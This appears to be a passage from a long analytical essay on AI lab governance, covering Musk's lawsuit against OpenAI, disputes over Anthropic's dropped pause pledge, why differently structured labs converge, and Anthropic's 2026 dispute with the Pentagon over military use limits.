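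A charitable purpose can be harder to escape, because it applies to the assets. A charity's directors can't take money given for a particular purpose and use it for something else just because they have changed their minds. The state attorney general can enforce the purpose, and in California a donor sometimes can too. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers explained this rule in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). She cited a 2005 case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university took the money but didn't appoint anyone qualified, and the court let the donor sue.

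A gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't create a charitable trust. Musk therefore argued that he had donated roughly $38 million on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. He had no written contract. When Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked why, his lawyer answered that Musk's relationship with Altman had been "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025 she had called it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

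Voluntary safety policies have recently gained a little legal force. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish under it. This makes it riskier for a lab to secretly ignore its framework, but the lab can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Brockman's journal

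In Musk's lawsuit, his lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes, which are unusually direct evidence of what one founder was thinking. They quoted several lines from November 6, 2017, to argue that Brockman had secretly planned a for-profit while assuring Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. The day after the judge's order, OpenAI published longer passages from the same notes. In the notes, "B-corp" means a benefit corporation.

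| What Musk's lawyers quoted | What the longer passages add |
| --- | --- |
| "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" | Earlier in the notes, Sutskever says he has "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy with a nonprofit |
| "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit"; if they created a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie" | Brockman then drafts what they should say instead: that they have concerns and want to see how fundraising goes |
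| Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" | Brockman has just written that he can't see them creating a for-profit "without a very nasty fight" |
| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | Brockman has just described a meeting in which Musk encouraged them to try raising donations |

The context helps Brockman most with the line about a lie, because he was refusing to make a commitment he thought might turn out to be false and looking for something true to say. It helps him less with the line about Musk's story, because he expected that Musk would be right to accuse them of dishonesty.

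According to OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever were considering Musk's demand that they commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time, and agreeing not to recruit its staff if they left. OpenAI says they never accepted because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then create a for-profit without him. This is plausible, but Brockman also gave Musk softer assurances. In September he sent word that he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure", and as late as January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. Neither statement was a commitment, though a donor could easily have taken either for one.

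Gonzalez Rogers also quoted notes about money that OpenAI's post leaves out. In September Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" A few days after the November meeting he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". These lines are good evidence that he had a financial motive for changing OpenAI's structure, but that motive doesn't by itself show that he lied about his plans.

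Musk's lawyers also quoted him selectively when they wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavor. In Brockman's full notes of the September 2017 call, Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit" to a B-corp or an ordinary corporation "or something" that was still essentially philanthropic. By then neither he nor Brockman treated the nonprofit form as permanent. But the notes don't show that the founders were insincere in 2015, since they were written almost two years later, after the estimates of compute costs had changed.

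In her January 2026 order, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a jury could infer fraud from Brockman's notes, but she didn't decide whether he had committed it. OpenAI had asked her to reject Musk's claims without a trial, so she had to read the evidence in the light most favorable to Musk. California law treats a promise as a false statement of fact if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it, and she wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" Musk about keeping the nonprofit. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World pointed out that other readings of the notes might be innocuous.

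### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk dropped his fraud claims three days before jury selection to "streamline" the case, so no jury ruled on them (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). The two claims left for trial, of his original 26 against OpenAI, were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. The judge had earlier dismissed three claims he brought on behalf of the OpenAI nonprofit because he had no right to sue for it, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026).

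Musk asked the court to award as much as $134 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm, restore OpenAI as a nonprofit research organization, and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

The trial began on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks, with 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's for-profit company to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had donated without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor.

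On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims came too late. Timing was the first question on the verdict form, so they never reached the others (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict immediately. The claim against Microsoft also failed.

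Musk had sued in August 2024. The time limit was three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, so he needed to show that he couldn't reasonably have discovered the problem before August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. OpenAI had sent him proposed terms for its for-profit company in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He testified that he came to understand what was happening in three phases, the last beginning around 2022, but The Ringer (2026) judged that this account didn't seem to capture the jury's attention.

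Musk did have some evidence that OpenAI hadn't told him everything. In 2019 Altman told him that investors in the new company should "never expect a profit". According to the judge's order, the company's profit cap was "north of $250 billion", and OpenAI had moved nearly all of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the company. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or the extent of the transfer.

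OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive", while Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The verdict is substantive in that it undercuts Musk's claim that he couldn't have known in time to sue, but it doesn't establish whether his donations created a trust or whether OpenAI broke it.

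The case also shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a pledge that a lab abandons gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of change has little evidence, but may miss the deadline by waiting for more. Musk needed to have believed OpenAI's reassurances to show that it had deceived him, but he also needed to stop believing them fairly quickly to sue in time. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being swindled, yet he kept paying for OpenAI's offices until September 2020.

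Federal courts normally hear an appeal only after the whole case is over, and Musk still had other claims pending. Molo planned to ask for permission to appeal sooner. Even with permission, Musk would have trouble winning, because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this jury's finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

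In July she appointed another judge to mediate the remaining claims, including Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026). She also issued an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims (Swift and Wilts, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, 2026). No appeals court seems to have ruled on the charity claims by early December.

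### Assurances that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier

Like Musk, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, thought OpenAI's donors had been promised something. In March 2018, he read about Altman's commercial plans and wondered whether the big donors knew. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no reason to take Musk's side, so his email is good evidence of the impression OpenAI had given.

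Anthropic has faced a similar charge, but from people who gave it their work or support. Ruben Bloom, who helps run the LessWrong forum, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company "commits to not push the frontier" of AI capabilities. They offered this as a reason to worry less about a safety-focused company joining the race. Mowshowitz had the same impression, and he thinks Anthropic knew people were making major life decisions based on it and did nothing to correct them.

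Anthropic seems never to have published such a promise. The closest statement in its 2023 *Core views* was that it generally didn't publish research on improving capabilities, because it didn't want to speed up progress. A company can keep that research private and still release the best model on the market. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said its largest version beat rival models on most common tests.

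Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, concedes that the evidence for Anthropic's promise not to push the frontier is mostly private and looks ambiguous to outsiders. People may also have turned a cautious statement into a firm one as they repeated it. But Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, thinks talk of not pushing the frontier did significantly more than the Responsible Scaling Policy to attract people who cared about safety. This suggests that people did rely on the assurances, although it doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders authorized them.

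### The dispute over what the pause policy promised

The evidence about the pause pledge is better, because Anthropic published the policy and its staff defended it in public. One critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pledge to pause, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". He also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether it would, and by April 2026 the market's estimate was close to zero.

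Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Odysseus. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

But Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The 2023 version required the board to approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy clearly stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Thomas agrees that critics have taken Hubinger's comment out of context.

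Much of the dispute is over what "commitment" means. A company can commit to following a rule while it is in force, or to keeping the rule in force even when it puts the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic can fairly claim to have kept the first kind of commitment, since it doesn't seem to have broken any of its rules before changing them. Its employees implied the second kind when they invoked Odysseus tied to the mast, because the ropes would have been useless if he could have untied them when he heard the Sirens.

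Karnofsky answers the charge of broken promises by saying the policy was always supposed to change as Anthropic learned more, and he regards the 2026 rewrite as a natural development. Habryka acknowledges that before the rewrite Karnofsky had already described the policy as a weaker kind of commitment. But Karnofsky didn't work at Anthropic when it adopted the policy in 2023, so his consistency is little evidence of what its leaders intended then.

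Thomas gives a less flattering account than Karnofsky, though he also prefers the new policy. He says that no version of the policy clearly defined "commitment", and that Anthropic had no secret document that defined it more precisely. In his view, the company, much of the original text and many employees "presented a much more ironclad view" than the 2026 policy reflects. He calls this poor judgment and includes himself in the criticism. Thomas works for Anthropic, so his account is some of the strongest evidence that outsiders had good reason to expect more than the company delivered.

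Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz doesn't argue that Anthropic should have kept the rule either, and he credits the company with announcing the change before it needed to break the rule. But he objects that people relied on the pledge, and that dropping it made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another's promises.

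The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of promises helps explain how Anthropic could be right to change the policy and still owe people something. *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) argues that promises matter because of the expectations people deliberately create in others. Someone who creates such an expectation may have a duty to fulfill it, or at least to take reasonable steps to prevent the losses it could cause, such as by giving a warning. Anthropic's announcement warned people who were still deciding whether to work for the company, but it came too late for anyone who had already joined because of the pledge.

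Thomas says that many Anthropic employees could see early discussion of something like the new policy by January 2025, well before the public knew a change was possible. That May, Anthropic was still publicly calling the existing policy a commitment. The early discussion doesn't show that Anthropic had already decided to change it, and Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved the rewrite only shortly before publication. Still, Anthropic could have told the public that it was reconsidering the pledge.

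It is uncertain how much people relied on the pledge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues that Anthropic and its staff used it to dismiss critics, recruit researchers and promote voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas accepts that the policy played some role in recruitment, but says its regulatory aim was to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them. Others discounted the policy from the start, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, who says he never gave it any credence.

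Karnofsky has complained that people treat these policies as hard commitments, and he sees that as another reason to avoid making them. Mowshowitz replies that the commitments had force because people got angry when they were broken. Anthropic has told everyone that its new goals are not firm promises, which reduces the penalty for breaking its word ($L$ in the earlier formula). Habryka wants the company to describe its plans with the word "intending" instead of "committed".

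Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to release its models almost regardless of which safeguards are ready. But in April he promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. The six-week training delay Anthropic announced in November probably does not yet meet that standard, though the company may extend it in January.

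## Why labs founded differently came to behave alike

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, and DeepMind as a start-up that Google soon bought. They now sell similar products to similar customers. If legal form or founding purpose determined how a lab behaves, these labs should still differ in most of what they do. The comparison is only a rough natural experiment, because the labs also differ in age, wealth and leadership.

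The comparison also includes Meta and Mistral. Meta, which owns Facebook, never claimed to be anything but a business. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 as an ordinary company that promised to release models openly. The table shows where the six labs stood in late 2026.

| Lab | Legal form | Source of capital | Paid products | Open weights | Military work | Lobbying and politics |
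| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | Microsoft, SoftBank and other private investors | ChatGPT subscriptions and ads; models for businesses | Some smaller models | Supplies classified networks | Asked in 2025 for relief from state AI laws |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; a trust elects most directors | Public shareholders, Amazon, Google | Claude, mainly for businesses | None | Lost its Pentagon work after refusing two uses | Backed California's SB 53 |
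| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary public company | Google's profits | Gemini subscriptions; cloud services | Smaller models | Allows classified use for "any lawful purpose" | Asked in 2025 for federal law to override state AI laws |
| xAI | Ordinary company; part of Musk's SpaceX since February 2026 | SpaceX and outside investors | Grok subscriptions; models for businesses | Some older models | Supplies military networks | Sued California over an AI disclosure law |
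| Meta | Ordinary public company | Advertising profits and loans | Mostly free assistants that support its ad business | Llama models; its 2026 model Muse Spark was closed at launch | Opened Llama to the US military in 2024 | Funds groups that oppose strict state AI laws |
| Mistral | Ordinary French company | Private investors, including the chip-equipment maker ASML | Chatbot subscriptions; models and services for businesses | Many, including large models | Works with the French armed forces | Sought to weaken and delay the EU's AI Act |

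All six labs earn money from AI or use it to support another business that makes money, and all six have worked with armed forces. Their legal forms vary much more than their conduct and don't predict it well. Mistral has no special duty to the public, yet it gives away more of its best work than either lab overseen by a body meant to protect its mission. A challenger with few customers can gain a lot by giving models away, whereas a leader that does so mostly helps its rivals.

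### xAI's thirteen months as a benefit corporation

According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Musk's company xAI registered in Nevada as a standard for-profit in March 2023. In April it became a benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment".

xAI gave up that status in May 2024. It announced a $6 billion funding round the same month, so investors may have wanted the change, but xAI never said so, and Anthropic has raised far more money as a public benefit corporation. In June 2024 xAI picked Memphis for a huge data center, which it powered partly with gas turbines that brought complaints about air pollution. A benefit corporation would have had to report on effects like these. Nothing public shows that xAI dropped the status to avoid such a report.

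Hardly anyone noticed when xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, so a lab can evidently get credit for a legal form it no longer has. JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism* appeared after xAI's filing, when OpenAI's own plan to become a benefit corporation was already public. It still described xAI as a benefit corporation and presented it as typical of a growing trend among AI start-ups.

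### Two attempts to measure the labs' conduct

On November 19, 2026, the day of Anthropic's share sale, the AI Now Institute published *Public Good or Private Gain?* by the law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026). The study compared the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' actions. Google is a useful baseline because it has an ordinary corporate structure. If the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic worked, those two companies should have resisted commercial pressure better than Google did.

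Lévesque found that the three companies describe their missions in nearly the same words and organize themselves differently to pursue them, but then converge on for-profit goals. Lévesque writes that "they all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of their financial interest. The main cause is the cost of training and running AI, which forces them to keep raising money. In *Coming Soon* (2026), an abstract published two weeks earlier, Lévesque predicted that stock market listings would weaken the incentive to put mission first. But listings also give outsiders some new tools, such as shareholder campaigns and securities disclosure rules.

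The labs have come to behave alike, but they don't resolve every conflict between their commitments and their business in favor of business. Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon in February 2026 and lost business over it. Three companies are also too few to show that a lab's structure has no effect. OpenAI might have changed faster without its nonprofit board, and there is no comparable company to test this against.

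*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covered more companies with a more explicit method. In 2023 and 2024, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 16 companies, including commitments to test models before release, protect model weights and report on risks. Wang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point for each indicator if they found one of its own public documents showing that it had done what the indicator described. They counted only documents available by the end of 2024.

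| Result | Score |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, the highest | 83% |
| Average of the 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

OpenAI's score is equivalent to meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple's to meeting four. Apple didn't sign until July 2024, so it had less than six months to publish anything. Of the 16 companies, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero on protecting model weights.

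The six highest scorers were those five and Meta. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, and each scored at least 60%. Two had unusual legal structures and four were ordinary companies. Being a frontier lab therefore predicted a good score better than legal form did, as one would expect if these labs face the same scrutiny and copy one another's documents.

The scores measure what companies disclose, though, so a company that protects its weights well but doesn't say how may score too low. Scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues excluded press reports. The news that OpenAI had refused its superalignment team the chips it asked for therefore could not lower OpenAI's score.

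### The same costs and customers

Labs with different aims buy chips from the same few suppliers and compete for the same researchers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to be more careful, but being careful didn't make a frontier model cheaper to train. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion, a figure Mowshowitz took from its prospectus.

Customers also push labs to behave alike. A bank that wants an AI system to write software will compare the labs on price, reliability and security, and a lab that ignores those preferences loses the sale regardless of the mission stated in its certificate of incorporation.

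Four labs with different structures relaxed their rules on military or intelligence uses within about thirteen months, which shows how quickly a shared customer can make labs behave alike. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. That June, Anthropic announced exceptions to its rules so that selected government agencies could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. In November, Meta, whose license had prohibited military uses of Llama, made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025.

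In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of related documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies, including those that had promised to benefit humanity, agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Each agreement also had a clause on sharing information in both directions.

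This explanation is weaker where customers want different things. It can't easily explain why labs adopted similar safety policies, which few customers had asked for.

### Imitation and shared staff

Sociologists have a broader account of why organizations in one field come to resemble each other. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell called the process isomorphism in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). They argued that organizations grow alike even when this doesn't make them work any better, and they described three kinds of pressure:

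- Coercive pressure comes from governments and from organizations that others depend on. The Pentagon's contract terms are an example.
- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who don't know what works copy an organization that seems successful or respectable.
- Normative pressure comes from professions. People with the same training, who move between the same employers, bring along the same idea of how to do things properly.

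Nobody has proved that any AI safety policy prevents a catastrophe. Under such extreme uncertainty, DiMaggio and Powell would expect labs to copy one another a lot. The safety frameworks that other labs published after Anthropic's fit that prediction, as does OpenAI's later exception for rivals' conduct.

Staff move between labs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike joined them in 2024 after resigning from OpenAI. Musk hired xAI's founding team from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, among others. Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers for its new superintelligence lab in 2025. Someone who has run a release process at one lab will probably set up a similar one at the next.

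But employees of different companies may come to resemble each other without their companies doing so. In the June 2026 primary for a New York congressional seat, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed Alex Bores, who supported states' right to pass AI safety laws. Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that the biggest donors among OpenAI's employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. Their views matched those of Anthropic's staff and leaders, but this didn't change how Brockman spent his money.

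An organization can also copy a structure without giving it any power. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) used governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes to study Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and found similar problems at all four. Ethics staff lost authority and had trouble taking concerns to senior managers, deadlines left less time for review, and responsibility was split between departments. Frimpong distinguishes this from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show, because here the reviewers may work sincerely and still not affect the decision.

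Frimpong attributes the problems to competition, but all four companies compete intensely, so the study has no company facing less competition to compare them with. Large firms may sideline their ethics staff for other reasons.

Labs can become more alike without getting worse. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen compared OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and proposed a law requiring every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. Such a law would use coercive isomorphism deliberately, making the labs more alike by forcing the careless ones to adopt a safeguard.

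### Selection

Frontier labs could also come to look alike although none of them ever changed. Suppose investors fund 100 new labs. Eighty would refuse any money that threatened their founding commitments, and 20 would accept it. Neither kind ever changes its mind. In each funding cycle, a lab that accepts such money has an 80% chance of staying at the frontier, and one that refuses has a 40% chance. After $n$ cycles, the ratio of refusers to accepters at the frontier is

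$$\frac{80}{20}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.8}\right)^n = 4\times 0.5^n.$$

| Funding cycles | Refusers left | Accepters left | Refusers' share of the frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 1 | 32 | 16 | 67% |
| 2 | 13 | 13 | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 20% |

The labs that refused to compromise their principles for money either still exist or have closed. They no longer train frontier models, so nobody includes them in a list of leading labs. Someone who looked only at the frontier would miss them and see a principled industry turn commercial, and might conclude that money had corrupted it.

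The same logic can also explain broken pledges. Suppose all 100 labs make the same founding promise, but 20 would always have dropped it if it became too expensive. If labs that keep the promise are more likely to fail, most of the survivors will eventually be labs that broke it. Sutskever's 2016 email about sharing less science in the future fits this explanation better than one in which the lab gradually lost its ideals.

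EleutherAI is one group that left the frontier. Volunteers started it in 2020 to build an open copy of GPT-3, and in 2022 it released a model with 20 billion parameters, then among the largest that anyone could download. It became a small nonprofit in 2023 and focused on studying how models work. It still publishes openly, but it doesn't appear in comparisons of frontier labs, including this table. Safe Superintelligence has so far avoided selling products, but it isn't in the table either because it hasn't released a model.

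Other labs dropped out for different reasons. The AI Now Institute recalled that in early 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI all looked like serious challengers to the big technology companies. Two years later, only OpenAI and Anthropic remained among the key players, both with backing from those companies. Raising capital improves a lab's chances but doesn't guarantee its survival. Inflection, a public benefit corporation, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and Microsoft hired most of its staff nine months later.

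Selection also can't explain every change inside the surviving labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google rewrote their own military rules without any lab having to disappear. Researchers don't seem to have measured how much selection matters. To do so, they would need to follow every lab founded in a given year, including the failures, and check whether the ones that fell behind had kept more of their promises.

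### Differences that persist

The labs still differ in some large ways. Anthropic has never released the weights of a Claude model, while Mistral has made open weights a selling point. OpenAI shows ads in ChatGPT, and Anthropic has promised not to put any in Claude. Google can pay for its models with money from its other businesses, so it could survive a bad year in AI more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI.

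The labs also want different laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given millions of dollars to a political group that opposes state-by-state AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Stricter rules might benefit Anthropic commercially, since it already does much of what they would require, but a lab that cared only about its freedom to act would be unlikely to fund their supporters.

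### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The most expensive of these differences so far concerns military use. Anthropic had worked willingly with the armed forces, and its models were running on classified networks before its rivals' were. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes this description, and the dates that follow, from a court opinion:

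| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language in AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth meets Dario Amodei and gives Anthropic until February 27 to accept it |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude is a "significant supply chain risk" |
| March 6 | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |

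Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so it could lift that limit as the technology improves. It opposed mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that better technology wouldn't remove. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations its software may support.

On the evening of February 27, after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks. OpenAI said the deal respected limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to Anthropic's, but it accepted the "lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI tightened the contract's language days later, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

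In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90% of Anthropic's classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael had strong reason to play down the Pentagon's loss of Claude. He also said that relying on a single lab had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, so Anthropic would probably have lost its exclusive position anyway.

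The Pentagon's decision is a small example of selection. Its suppliers now include only labs that accept its terms, so a survey of them would make AI companies look more alike than they are.

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In its prospectus, it warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan. But the company also gained some goodwill. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within days of the refusal, and Anthropic later held the largest share sale in history.

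Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.

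On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority thought the department could reasonably worry that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company doesn't become a supply chain risk in the legal sense by openly enforcing limits on how its product is used (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

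On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent reported later that month that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won in one court and lost in the other, and the Pentagon has replaced it.

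### Legal form, leadership or market position

In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), corporate governance scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue that a lab's legal form affects how it can justify a military contract. In their view, Anthropic exists to build safe AI, so its directors have to judge a contract by that purpose. OpenAI's foundation now plans to spend its share of the company's profits on charity, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and other programs. OpenAI can therefore present a military contract as a source of money for good causes, which Anthropic can't do.

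The distinction is real, but it doesn't seem to have decided this case. OpenAI defended its contract by saying it contained the same kind of limits that Anthropic wanted, not by pointing to the charity the contract would fund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not yet appointed a majority of Anthropic's board in February, so it could not have forced a refusal by itself. An ordinary company can also turn down military work, as Google did in 2018 when its staff protested Project Maven. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more legal protection if they refuse, but the law would also have let them sign.

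Anthropic's market position meant it could afford to lose the contract, but doesn't explain why it refused the Pentagon's terms. The contract was worth at most $200 million, under 1% of what the company earned in the first nine months of 2026. That sum was an even smaller share of Google's revenue, and Google accepted the terms. The threatened penalty was also much larger than the contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors that supply Anthropic's computing power and sell its models. If Hegseth's order to contractors had survived in court, Anthropic could have lost both the computing power and the sales. Its leaders knew before they refused that he was threatening to blacklist the company.

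That leaves leadership as the most plausible explanation. Amodei and his co-founders had firm views about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and they ran the company. Their staff mostly shared those views, so some researchers might have left if the company had given in.

But the same leaders withdrew the pause pledge in the same week that they refused two military uses. Both decisions make sense if they thought a pause would let careless rivals set the pace, while the refusal would not put Anthropic behind. On that reading, a lab's leaders determine which principles it cares about, but it keeps only those it thinks it can follow without falling behind its rivals.

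One decision by one company can't show whether legal form or leadership matters more. The evidence for legal form would be stronger if Anthropic's founders left and a board chosen by the Trust then refused a similar demand. If a new chief executive at OpenAI or Google turned down the Pentagon's terms under the existing structure, that would be better evidence for leadership.
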